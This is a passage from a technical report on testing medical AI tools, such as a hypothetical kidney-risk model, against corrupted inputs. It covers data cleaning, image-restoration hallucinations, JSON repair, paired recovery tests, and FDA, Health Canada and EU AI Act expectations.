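| Wrong labels in the training data | 23.8% | 61.9% | 4.8% | 81.0% |

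Outlier repair did the most harm. The software replaced unusual values with a typical one, such as the column's average. One of its rules flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average. In the kidney tool, with an average creatinine of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that rule would flag every result above 2.5 and replace it with 1.0, making the patients with the worst kidney function look healthy.

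Guha and colleagues had no verified clean version of the data, so they could not tell how many of the flagged values were errors. The results therefore apply to common cleaning software as people use it, and a repair that changed only actual errors might do better. The results also depend on the fairness measure. Label repair improved equal opportunity in most cases, but it more often worsened than improved predictive parity, which compares how often positive predictions are right in each group.

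The study covered 40 combinations of dataset, group, type of error and fairness measure. At least one cleaning method did not reduce fairness in 37 of them, and at least one improved both fairness and accuracy in 17. A team should therefore compare how several methods perform for each patient group in its own data before choosing one.

### Restored medical images

Software that restores or converts medical images can add or remove signs of disease. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, demonstrated this with networks that convert one type of brain MRI image into another. One network, a CycleGAN, learns to make its output resemble a collection of target images. The team varied the share of target images that showed a tumour from 0% to 100%. When none of them showed a tumour, the CycleGAN removed tumours from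 patients' scans, and when all of them did, it added tumours to scans of healthy brains.

The design was deliberately extreme, and the separate classifier used to detect tumours in the converted images was only 80% accurate. A simpler network, trained to match each pixel of a paired image, was much less affected and failed mainly when its training data contained no tumours. Cohen and colleagues advise against using such converted images for diagnosis but do not object to using them as extra training data.

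In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks that reconstruct MRI or CT images from incomplete measurements. They added small card symbols and letters to the original images to see whether these details survived. One CT network, trained only on images of ellipses, erased them completely. An MRI network preserved the details, but changes too small to see in the original produced realistic false structures in its output. Three networks gave worse images when they received more measurements than in training, although more measurements should improve the image. This may happen in practice because hospitals can change the number of measurements between scans.

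Antun and colleagues searched for the most harmful small changes, so their results do not show how often such failures occur in practice. Older reconstruction methods coped with the same changes, but later work disputes that this is a general advantage. The review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* cites a study by Darestani and colleagues in which traditional methods were also sensitive to these problems. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) argues that learned methods can outperform the best traditional ones, but that doing so makes them less stable.

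Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have since measured how much a restoration recovers. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) divide each restored image into small patches, compare them with the same patches of a reference image, and flag those whose medium-sized details do not match. The table shows their results for 196 patches from four MRI scans.

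| Image | Patches flagged |
|---|---|
| Full measurements, standard reconstruction | 2 (1.0%) |
| Half of the measurements, standard reconstruction | 22 (11.2%) |
| A third of the measurements, standard reconstruction | 60 (30.6%) |
| A third of the measurements, restored by a neural network | 43 (21.9%) |
| A third of the measurements, restored by a traditional method | 42 (21.4%) |

Both restorations helped, but neither came close to replacing the missing measurements. The network's images were still worse than standard images made from half the measurements. But they looked clean and scored only slightly below the full images on a common measure of similarity, so a radiologist would have little reason to distrust them. Four scans are too few for a reliable error rate, and some flagged differences may not matter clinically.

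The same study tested a network that sharpens CT images. It flagged 3.7% of patches when the images resembled the training data and 6.5% when they came from a different scanner setting. In one example, the network showed fat as air, which matters because radiologists look for air where it should not be.

False details also occur in commercial systems. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of accelerated brain MRI with learned reconstruction. Image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of sequences, but 84.8% contained new artefacts, some of which could be mistaken for disease. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* reports that the risk of false details rises as scans become faster, and that excessive smoothing can imitate a sign of prostate cancer.

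*The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) lists greater comfort, shorter waiting lists and fewer motion artefacts among the advantages of faster scans. Because patients have to lie still for less time, the image may be better before any correction. In *Application of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Combined Super-Resolution and Partial Fourier*, two readers compared standard and enhanced MRI scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The enhanced scans had better overall quality, and lesion size did not differ significantly. Only 31 of the 40 scans showed a lesion, so the study could easily have missed an error that affects one lesion in 50.

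Testers also need a way to check the software that detects false details. *HalluGen* (2025) deliberately generates realistic false details, so testers know where they are and can count how many the software finds.

### Removing adversarial noise

Purification is an inferred correction for images that an attacker may have altered. A common version adds random noise to the image, which masks the attacker's small changes. A generative model then removes the noise and makes the image more like the images it was trained on.

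Noise strong enough to hide an attack can also hide a hairline fracture, and the purifier may then draw an intact bone. Testers should therefore measure accuracy on clean images with and without purification, as well as on attacked ones. They should also assume that the attacker knows about the purifier and can search for changes that survive it, because a test that attacks only the original classifier will overstate the protection. Because the noise is random, testers need to repeat each attack several times.

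Purification is of little use for a short table, because a slightly lowered potassium value looks ordinary and leaves nothing unusual to remove.

### Repairing text and JSON

Software often exchanges data in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. Suppose the kidney tool should receive this message:

```
{"age": 71, "creatinine": 14.2, "potassium": 6.1, "urine_output": 0.2}
```

The connection drops, and only the beginning arrives:

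```
{"age": 71, "creatinine": 1
```

A repair program can add the missing bracket and produce valid JSON with a creatinine of 1, which is healthy, when the true value was 14.2. If the developers ask a language model to complete the record, it may also fill in typical values for potassium and urine output. The completed record would pass every format and range check.

Repairs to punctuation are much safer than repairs to values. A program can delete an extra comma or replace the wrong type of quotation mark without changing the data. Afterwards, it should confirm that the repaired message contains the same field names and values as the original. If the original breaks off inside a value or before a required field, the program should request the message again.

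Spelling correction has the same weakness. "Hypekalaemia" is one letter away from both "hyperkalaemia" (too much potassium) and "hypokalaemia" (too little). A language model may use the rest of the note to select the right one, but if the note gives no clue, the model can only select the more common word.

Developers also repair the output of language models. If a program expects a number and the model writes "20%", converting it to 0.20 is reversible, but converting "moderately high" to 0.7 is a guess. Some systems prevent format errors by allowing the model to produce only valid JSON, which doesn't guarantee that the values are correct. If the format requires a creatinine value and the source document contains none, the model has to invent one, so the format should also allow "not available".

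### The paired test

To find out whether a correction helps, testers run three versions of each record through the system: the clean original, a damaged copy and the damaged copy after correction. They then calculate the share of the lost accuracy that the correction restores:

recovery = (corrected accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy)

Suppose the kidney tool is right for 90% of clean records, 70% of damaged ones and 86% of corrected ones. The recovery is (86 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.8. If an unflagged patch counts as correct, the same formula gives a recovery of (78.1 − 69.4) / (99.0 − 69.4) = 0.29 for the neural network in Kc and colleagues' MRI results.

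Recovery is unreliable when the damage has little effect. If accuracy is 90% on clean inputs, 89% on damaged inputs and 91% on corrected inputs, recovery is 2 (twice the accuracy lost), although accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points.

Recovery also hides new errors. The table shows one way in which 1,000 invented records could produce a recovery of 0.8.

| | Right after correction | Wrong after correction | Total |
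|---|---|---|---|
| Right when damaged | 680 | 20 | 700 |
| Wrong when damaged | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The correction rescued 180 records and spoiled 20, for a net gain of 160. The accuracies would be the same if it had rescued 160 and spoiled none, or rescued all 300 and spoiled 140. The team can tell these cases apart only by comparing results record by record.

The 20 newly wrong records need their own limit because they may affect different patients and cause more serious harm. Suppose the 180 rescued records were false alarms about healthy patients, and the 20 new errors are missed cases of kidney failure. If the hospital considers a missed case ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the correction prevents 180 units of harm but causes 200, so it is harmful overall despite its recovery of 0.8. A hospital might therefore allow no more than 1 newly missed case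 in 1,000 corrected records. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 independent corrected records with no such case to support that limit.

A fourth run tests the correction on records that were never damaged. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 records are damaged and the correction also runs on the other 99,000. If it spoils 0.2% of those, it causes 198 new errors, more than the net gain of 160. A rule that converts every creatinine result above 10 carries this risk, because it will convert true results of 15 as well as results in the wrong unit.

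The team should also compare correction with refusal. Correcting the damaged records leaves 140 wrong scores, compared with 300 if they are processed unchanged. If the tool can recognise the damage and ask a person to check the records instead, most of those 140 errors might be avoidable, though this would take longer.

### Conditions for using a correction

The tool should apply the same correction in validation as in use. Sisk and colleagues note that developers often fill in missing values for a whole validation group at once, but the deployed tool processes one patient at a time. Such a validation uses information that the tool will not have in use. Developers should freeze the imputation rule after training, store it with the model and apply it to each test record separately. Any change to the correction requires a new paired test, even if the model stays the same.

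The system should keep the original input, because people may later find that the correction was wrong. It should also log each change and show it to the user. The table gives an invented entry for a laboratory that has confirmed it reports in µmol/L.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Received | Creatinine 88, no unit, laboratory B, 06:14 |
| Rule | Version 3: results from laboratory B are in µmol/L, so divide by 88.4 |
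| Used by the model | 1.0 mg/dL |
| Shown on the ward | "Creatinine 88 read as µmol/L (1.0 mg/dL). Check the laboratory report." |

The log also shows how often each rule runs. A sudden rise suggests that something has changed at the source and that the odds behind the rule may no longer hold.

If the tool has estimated a value, its output should reflect the uncertainty. Multiple imputation does this by drawing several plausible values and calculating a score for each. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients in hospital with COVID-19, proposes reporting the range of the resulting risks along with their average. For the kidney tool, five draws for a missing creatinine might be 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 6.2, with scores of 4%, 4%, 6%, 9% and 78%. The average is about 20%, but the range of 4% to 78% is more useful to a doctor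 because it shows that the decision depends on the missing test. Filling in the average creatinine of 1.0 would have shown a risk of about 5%, with no sign of this uncertainty.

The tool should not correct an input when plausible repairs would lead to different decisions and neither the record nor its source shows which repair is right. A nurse can order a blood test for the patient with the missing creatinine, but nobody may think to order one if the tool shows 5%.

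## What do medical-device regulators expect to see?

Medical-device regulators expect a manufacturer to state which inputs its device accepts, test how the device handles other inputs, and monitor inputs after the device goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicitly recommends malformed-input testing for AI devices in advisory documents. The law behind those documents is much more general.

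### What is binding in the United States

To sell the kidney tool in the United States as a medical device, a company would send FDA a marketing submission with evidence that the tool is safe and effective. Most devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA).

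Two binding rules bear most directly on input testing, though neither mentions malformed inputs. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity requirements for devices that can connect to the internet. The Quality Management System Regulation, in force since February 2, 2026, makes manufacturers follow the international standard ISO 13485, which requires procedures for verifying and validating a design.

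FDA makes its specific requests in two guidance documents. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is final and covers all devices that contain software. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft and covers devices that use AI models. In both, "should" means that FDA recommends something but does not require it, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

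| Document | Status | Relevance to bad inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Law | Requires a reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, but names no tests |
| Quality Management System Regulation | Regulation | Requires design verification and validation |
| Cybersecurity guidance | Final advice, issued February 3, 2026 | Recommends evidence on malformed and unexpected inputs |
| AI guidance | Draft advice, issued January 7, 2025 | Recommends fuzz testing and several other checks on inputs |

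FDA had still not finalized the AI draft guidance almost 21 months after publishing it. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA made finalizing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The draft is a good indication of what reviewers will ask, but it isn't a fixed checklist because the final text may differ.

### Section 524B and cyber devices

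Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to a cyberattack. FDA considers a device able to connect to the internet if it has a USB port, a serial port or Bluetooth, even if the manufacturer doesn't intend anyone to connect it. The kidney tool receives its data over a hospital network, so it would qualify.

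The manufacturer of a cyber device has three main duties:

- It must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale.
- It must have processes that provide a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and it must release patches.
- It must provide a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in the device, including those from outside suppliers.

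The list of components is useful for input testing because many of the faults that fuzzers find are in outside libraries. If a researcher reports a new fault in a library that decodes messages, the company can immediately check whether the kidney tool uses that library.

Fuzz testing falls under the second duty. FDA recommends security test reports as part of the evidence for a reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, which it considers when deciding whether a device is safe and effective. In one example from the guidance, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption to resist a newly identified threat. If the company could not provide adequate data, FDA would probably find the product not substantially equivalent, so it could not reach the market through a 510(k). The kidney tool might face the same problem if an attacker could crash its parser with a malformed message. A company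 can omit fuzz testing without breaking an explicit rule, but it would need other convincing evidence.

### Malformed inputs in the cybersecurity guidance

In the guidance, FDA asks manufacturers for "details and evidence" of several kinds of vulnerability testing. It lists robustness and fuzz testing under "abuse or misuse cases, malformed and unexpected inputs". FDA defines fuzz testing as creating malformed or unexpected data, or sequences of calls, to verify that the software handles them appropriately. Checking only for crashes does not fully meet this definition. The kidney tool could accept "1.4e4" without crashing and still give a wrong score, so the company also needs to state the appropriate response to each kind of input.

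FDA sets no minimum duration, coverage or number of inputs for fuzzing. It asks for the name, version and settings of each testing tool, who did the testing and how independent they were of the developers. If an outside firm did the work, the company should submit the firm's original report. In all cases, the company should assess every finding and justify any decision to postpone a fix or leave a fault unfixed. The campaign record shown earlier for the kidney tool's parser would need two additions: the fuzzer's name and version, and the identity of the testers.

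Elsewhere in the guidance, FDA recommends checking that all data from external sources is well formed and follows the expected protocol or specification and, where appropriate, that values are in range. It warns that cryptographic authentication can show that nobody altered a message, but not that its content is valid. For example, the kidney tool would misread a creatinine result of 0.35 mmol/L even if it carried the laboratory's genuine digital signature.

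For each communication path, manufacturers should explain what the device is meant to do in unexpected circumstances. FDA's example is a connection that ends mid-transfer. For the kidney tool, the company could state that the parser rejects the incomplete record, requests it again and shows no score in the meantime. A test can then check each step.

FDA also recommends describing how the system would respond to an attack that could harm several patients at once. For the kidney tool, this description would cover the memory errors described earlier, in which one patient's message alters another patient's values.

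FDA notes that an attacker could seek out a fault that occurs only sporadically in normal use and trigger it continuously. A low frequency estimate in the risk assessment therefore doesn't justify leaving an exploitable fault unfixed.

The February 2026 edition replaced one from June 2025. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that some of the revisions were made to match the new quality regulation. The AI draft came out before that regulation took effect, so it cites the old one, and FDA says it will update these references.

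The guidance may also leave a gap for retrained models. FDA accepts much less cybersecurity documentation for device changes that are unlikely to affect security. Its examples include algorithm changes that don't alter the software's structure or connections. Retraining the kidney model could fit that description. The parser would work as before, but the new model might respond very differently to a damaged value that the parser accepts. The company should therefore rerun its corrupted-input tests after retraining, even if it can reuse the parser's fuzzing results.

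### Fuzz testing in the AI draft

In Section XII of the AI draft, FDA also recommends that sponsors, the companies that make submissions, explain how their cybersecurity testing is appropriate for the model's risks. It recommends at least "malformed input (fuzz) testing" and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system as an attacker would.

The explanation matters as much as the tests. The FDA lists seven risks that attackers could create or increase: data poisoning, theft or reconstruction of the model, evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift. Fuzzing a parser addresses few of these directly. The table shows how the company might complete the explanation for the kidney tool. The tests in the last column are suggestions, not FDA requirements.

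| Risk | Would fuzzing the parser find it? | A more suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| A malformed message crashes the tool or corrupts its memory | Often | Fuzzing with sanitizers |
| Evasion: someone lowers a potassium value slightly to prevent an alert | No, because the record is valid | Search for small changes within the accepted range that switch off the alert |
| Data poisoning: someone alters the training records | No, because the attack happens before training | Alter some stored records and check whether the integrity controls detect it |
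| Drift: someone shifts the incoming values slowly over time | No, because each record looks normal | Replay data with a gradual shift and measure how long monitoring takes to detect it |

The draft does not specify whether the fuzzer should target the parser, the model or both. Fuzzing the parser is the natural minimum because the draft builds on the cybersecurity guidance. If the company also fuzzes the model, it needs a different test oracle, such as the rule that raising creatinine alone should not lower the score. It should report the two campaigns separately so that readers do not mistake a clean parser result for evidence about the model.

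To counter evasion, FDA suggests strictly checking that inputs match expected patterns and training the model on attacked examples (adversarial training). This training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and FDA wants sponsors to explain how they manage that trade-off.

### Other requests about inputs

The rest of the draft contains at least as much about bad inputs as the cybersecurity section, but the requests are scattered. The last column of the table shows where in the submission FDA recommends putting each item.

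| Subject | What FDA recommends | Part of the submission |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted inputs | Describe the inputs, how they are entered, and the compatible input devices | Device Description |
| Instructions for users | Explain how to set up interfaces and prepare data, and what happens when inputs are lost | Labeling |
| Faults | Identify hazards in normal and fault conditions | Risk Management File |
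| Input quality control | Describe the criteria and how they suit the intended use | Software Description |
| Missing data in testing | Match the treatment in the finished device | Performance Testing |
| Robustness | Test foreseeable changes in input data, depending on the risk | Performance Testing or software testing |
| Monitoring | Look for missing values, duplicates and wrong data types | Risk Management File |
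| Security | Fuzz testing and penetration testing | Cybersecurity |

The labelling includes the user manual and other written material that comes with the device. For the kidney tool, it would contain the input specification and instructions for connecting a laboratory. FDA warns that fields with the same name can have different meanings. A manufacturer and a hospital may both have a field called "sex", but one may record sex at birth and the other the patient's own description. A schema check would not reveal the problem because the names match and every value is valid, so someone has to compare the definitions during installation.

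FDA asks that the labelling explain how losing an input affects performance if the loss "may prevent" the device from producing an output. This clearly covers a tool that stops when creatinine is missing. It arguably does not cover a tool that fills in an average of 1.0 and continues, because that tool still produces a score, even though doctors need a warning more in that case. The company should describe both situations.

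In a 1996 rule on device manufacturing, FDA asks manufacturers to consider faults in both normal and fault conditions and requires them to reduce any unacceptable risk. A list of fault classes, with the probability of harm from each, suits this analysis well. FDA also says the risk assessment should include installation, maintenance and users' interpretation of results, so a mistake in connecting a new laboratory belongs in the file along with a nurse's typing error.

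### Missing data and robustness tests

Developers may clean their training data by removing incomplete or incorrect records, as long as they describe what they did. FDA is stricter about test data. Sponsors should process it only in ways that keep it representative of the data the device will receive in use, and should show that their treatment of missing values matches the preprocessing in the final product.

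Excluding incomplete records from a test can overstate a tool's accuracy. Suppose a company has 1,000 test records, 100 of which lack a creatinine value. The tool is right for 810 of the 900 complete records and, after filling in the missing value, for 60 of the 100 incomplete ones. If the company drops the incomplete records, it reports an accuracy of 90%. If it includes them and handles them as the finished tool would, the accuracy is 87%. It should also report the 60% accuracy on incomplete records separately, because doctors need that figure when a patient has no creatinine result.

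FDA recommends testing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. This is the draft's closest equivalent to the corruption benchmarks described earlier, but FDA doesn't specify which corruptions or severities to test, or how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. An appendix mentions that image classifiers may be sensitive to shifts, rotation, changes in light and random noise, especially when people take the pictures with ordinary smartphones. For other devices, the sponsor has to decide which changes are foreseeable, and can use incident logs and the list of fault classes to support that choice.

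The draft's general advice on statistics also applies to tests of bad inputs. Sponsors should set the analysis plan and acceptance criteria before the study starts, and should not adjust the model after seeing the test results. If the test data contains several observations of one patient, the analysis should account for the correlation between them, because otherwise the confidence interval will be too narrow. The same correction is needed when a test uses ten damaged copies of one kidney record.

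FDA usually judges a study's main result by a 95% two-sided confidence interval. The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, which is slightly less strict. With no failures in n tests, the upper end of a two-sided interval is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. The 600 clean tests for unit errors would then support a limit of 0.6%, and the company would need about 740 tests to show that the failure rate is below 0.5%. This difference matters only if the company makes the failure rate a main result of its performance study, but planning for the larger number is a precaution that takes little extra work.

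FDA asks sponsors to explain fully how they generated any synthetic data and why it suits its purpose. It defines synthetic data as artificial data without real information about individuals, so a real patient's record that testers damaged by altering one value probably doesn't qualify. An explanation is still useful because, to interpret the result, a reviewer needs to know how testers damaged the record.

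### Quality checks that remove difficult cases

Some devices reject poor inputs before the model processes them. FDA recommends that sponsors describe these quality checks, including any made by other companies, and warns that the checks can make a device look more accurate than it is. A well-taken image may fail a check because the disease makes it hard to read.

The FDA illustrates this with two imaginary phone apps for detecting a skin disease. Both apps use the same diagnostic model, but app A rejects more images than app B. The figures below are invented.

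| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Images received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected as low quality | 200 | 50 |
| Correct among accepted images | 760 of 800 (95%) | 874 of 950 (92%) |
| Correct among all images, counting each rejection as an error | 76% | 87.4% |

App A looks better if the company reports only accepted images, even though its model is no better. FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases, examining those cases, and calculating the worst-case result in the last row. This result is deliberately harsh, since a visible refusal is usually less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis, but it keeps a company from improving its reported accuracy by refusing difficult patients.

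The same risk exists with tabular data. If a quality check in the kidney tool treated every creatinine above 10 as a probable error, the tool would refuse many of the patients with the worst kidney function. Its accuracy on the remaining patients could still look excellent.

### Monitoring after release

The AI draft describes monitoring for "corruption in the data pipeline", such as missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types. For the kidney tool, these would include a blank creatinine field, yesterday's record delivered a second time, and the word "pending" where a number should be.

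None of these checks would catch the unit error, because a creatinine of 0.35 is present, unique and numeric. FDA also lists shifts in input data as something to monitor. Monitoring them could reveal the error if the company tracks the share of records that fail the range check separately for each laboratory. A rise at one new laboratory might be too small to notice in the hospital's overall figures.

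Whether a company must submit a monitoring plan depends on the device's route to market. FDA generally does not require one for a 510(k), unless the rules for that type of device do. For a De Novo request, FDA may decide that a plan is necessary and then require one for all later devices of the same type. For a PMA, FDA can make a plan a condition of approval. With or without a plan, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to FDA.

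Those reports are a poor substitute for monitoring inputs. If the tool gives a wrong but plausible score, people may not connect a patient's deterioration with the device, in which case nobody will file a report.

### Does anyone ask for proof that corrections are safe?

Neither FDA document explicitly asks a manufacturer to prove that the device's automatic corrections are safe. The nearest requests cover parts of the problem:

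| Request | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the preprocessing of inputs | What the correction does | Whether the corrected value is right |
| Treat missing test data as the finished device does | The correction's effect on overall accuracy | Its effect on the corrected records alone |
| Examine inputs that fail a quality check | Records the device refuses | Records the device repairs and accepts |
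| Check that external data is well formed and, where appropriate, in range | Records with visible faults | Plausible values that a repair has invented |

The second request implies that a correction should work, but meeting the request would not prove that it does, because errors on a small share of records barely change overall accuracy.

The strongest argument for separate evidence comes from risk management. If the company says a correction reduces a risk, the correction is a risk control. The international standard ISO 14971, which FDA recognises, requires manufacturers to verify that each risk control is effective and to check whether it creates new risks. A rule that converts units can create a new risk by changing a value that correctly indicates kidney failure into one that looks healthy. The paired test of clean, damaged and corrected records provides suitable evidence on both points.

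ISO 14971 is a voluntary standard, so this is not an explicit legal requirement either. But if a company cites the standard in its submission and has no evidence about its corrections, regulators would have an obvious reason to ask for it.

### Health Canada and international documents

Health Canada's *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) is more direct than FDA's guidance about the input specification. It suggests that manufacturers describe the required input parameters, the input specifications and the source of each input, and list all compatible devices with their software and hardware versions. Versions can matter because an update to a scanner or laboratory system may change the data without changing the file format.

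Health Canada lists changes in "input format or quality" among the causes of declining performance that a risk analysis should consider. The list also includes alarm fatigue, which matters for a tool that flags many inputs for people to check, and automation bias, in which users rely on a device's output despite evidence against it. Automation bias makes silent failures more dangerous, because a doctor may trust a low risk score over a worrying laboratory report.

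Health Canada asks manufacturers how they preserved data integrity while preparing the data used to develop and test the model, including any imputation of missing values. This request does not require proof that the device corrects inputs safely in use.

The guidance applies to devices in Classes II to IV, not the lowest-risk class, Class I. It is advisory, and Health Canada describes its contents as information to consider and does not prescribe the same evidence for every device. A manufacturer that lacks an item should justify its absence or provide an alternative. The underlying Medical Devices Regulations are binding and require manufacturers to have objective evidence of safety and effectiveness.

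Health Canada also expects data to represent Canadian patients and clinical practice. Canadian laboratories normally report creatinine in µmol/L, so the kidney tool, which accepts only mg/dL, would reject nearly all their creatinine results. The company would have to add a unit conversion and test it before the tool could be useful in Canada.

Health Canada lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once Health Canada authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying for each one. The FDA has a similar scheme. A manufacturer could use such a plan to add support for more laboratories, with each new connection required to pass tests on a fixed set of malformed and wrong-unit records.

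Technical standards are mostly voluntary too. FDA publishes a list of recognised standards, and a manufacturer can declare conformity with one to support its submission. The AI draft recommends CR34971, a guide from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. AAMI has since published CR515:2025, which FDA recognised in February 2026. ISO's own document on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning is ISO/TS 24971-2. For security testing, the cybersecurity guidance names IEC 81001-5-1, ANSI/ISA 62443-4-1 and ANSI/UL 2900, but notes that they may meet only part of its recommendations.

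The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that works on common guidance, issued draft N93 in April 2026. The forum's documents have no legal force of their own, but regulators can adopt them. Health Canada, for example, uses the forum's definitions of machine-learning terms.

### Generative AI

FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on August 18. The paper imposes no requirements but asks for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale and other topics. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, and a draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

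The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes FDA's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports the approach but wants FDA to refine it.

This approach could help a company decide how much to test bad inputs. Suppose an assistant receives a creatinine value truncated from "3.96" to "3.". If it only drafts a summary that a doctor compares with the laboratory report, the doctor may notice the error. If it orders medication on its own, the patient may receive a wrong dose before anyone sees the value. The second system therefore needs a lower limit on wrong outputs and many more tests. The approach does not provide a test oracle, so the company still has to decide what a correct response to an incomplete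 or ambiguous message would be.

### What the public can see

The public sees far less of the evidence than FDA does. For most authorised devices, FDA publishes a summary of it. A 510(k) summary must have enough detail to explain why FDA found the device substantially equivalent, but companies can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

The AI draft recommends six main topics for these summaries: the fact that the device uses AI, how it uses AI, the type of model and its limitations, the data, the statistical confidence of its predictions, and plans for updates. Results of tests with malformed or corrupted inputs are not among them. FDA also offers an optional format called a model card, which includes known failure modes and known circumstances in which the inputs will differ from the development and validation data. A company could report its main input problems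 there.

FDA's example summary shows how little a reader might learn from one. It describes imaginary software that screens for "Disease X" from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The software checks each recording and shows an error message if the quality is too low. The summary omits how often recordings are rejected and how many of the rejected patients have the disease. It covers cybersecurity with a one-sentence statement that the company did the testing and provided the documents FDA recommends. A reader could not tell how long the fuzzer ran or whether it found anything.

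The example's validation study also excludes many of the inputs that cause trouble: recordings from other ECG machines, recordings that do not last 10 seconds, and data from patients whose records are incomplete, including those with no recorded race. Excluding recordings that the device would refuse is reasonable. But the software analyses only the ECG, so it would presumably still give a result for a patient whose race is missing. The study does not show whether the software works equally well for such patients, who may differ from the rest, for example because they arrived as emergencies.

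An audit of public summaries can count how many companies disclose robustness tests, but a company that followed FDA's example closely would disclose none, even if it had submitted hundreds of pages to the agency. A low count would therefore be good evidence of poor transparency but weak evidence of poor testing. Public adverse-event reports for AI devices are often incomplete or vague, so they don't make up for the missing information. A hospital that wants to know how a device handles bad inputs should ask the manufacturer for the test records or run its own tests before buying.

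### A sample record for the kidney tool

A reviewer should be able to trace each fault from the rule it breaks to the risk that remains. The record below shows this for two faults, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to a correction. In this example, the company has added a unit field to the tool. Laboratory B cannot fill in that field but has confirmed that it always reports in µmol/L. All the figures are invented. The last column follows the layout that FDA recommends in the AI draft.

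| Item | Wrong unit | No unit, laboratory B | Part of the submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Creatinine must arrive with the unit mg/dL | Laboratory B may omit the unit and must report in µmol/L | Device Description, Labeling |
| Fault | The unit field contains mmol/L or µmol/L | The unit field is empty | Risk Management File |
| Possible harm | The score hides kidney failure | A wrong conversion hides kidney failure | Risk Management File |
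| Expected response | Reject the record and name the unit | Divide by 88.4, repeat the range check and show the original value | Software Description |
| Test | Records of 740 patients, each with the unit and value changed once | Records of 3,700 patients, each run clean, damaged and corrected | Software testing for the first, Performance Testing for the second |
| Result | The tool rejected all 740, so at most 0.5% would get through | The correction missed no case that the clean record revealed, so the rate is at most 0.1% | The same as for the test |
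| Control | Unit check, with an error message on the ward | Conversion for laboratory B only, with a log and a notice on the ward | Risk Management File |
| Residual risk | A laboratory labels a result in mmol/L as mg/dL | Laboratory B switches to mg/dL without notice | Risk Management File, with a warning in Labeling |
| Monitoring | Share of rejected records each week, by laboratory | Share of converted values that fail the range check each day | Risk Management File |

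The separate record of the parser's fuzzing campaign belongs in the Cybersecurity section, and the risk file should refer to it for faults such as truncated messages. The company should also state which version of the product it tested and explain any difference from the version it will sell.

The two residual risks are not equally serious. If laboratory B switched to mg/dL, the tool would divide a normal result of 1.0 by 88.4 and get 0.01, which fails the range check. Almost every patient's record would fail this way, so staff would notice within hours. Only results of about 17.7 mg/dL or more, which indicate severe kidney failure, would pass, and the tool would misread them as very low creatinine. The company could catch these results by having a person check every converted value below 0.3.

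A wrong unit label is harder to control. The tests show that the tool rejects unsupported units, but they provide no evidence about a laboratory that writes "mg/dL" next to a value in mmol/L. The company would have to estimate from hospital logs how often this happens, and it could reduce the risk by comparing each result with the patient's previous one. Until it has done so, it should not claim that the unit check has eliminated unit errors.

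## What do the EU AI Act and other sectors' rules require?

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand errors and attacks. It also requires their providers, the companies that put them on the market, to document how they test them. The Act does not mention fuzzing or malformed inputs. Its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and European standards bodies are still working on the technical details.

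The Act treats two main groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The second is systems that are products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an independent assessment. Software that informs treatment normally needs one under EU medical-device law, so the kidney tool would be high-risk.

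### What Article 15 requires

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers accidental faults in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5.

Under paragraph 4, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. A nurse's typing error and a laboratory's change of unit are both examples. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act does not require it. *Recital 75* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it encounters certain anomalies or operates outside set boundaries. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

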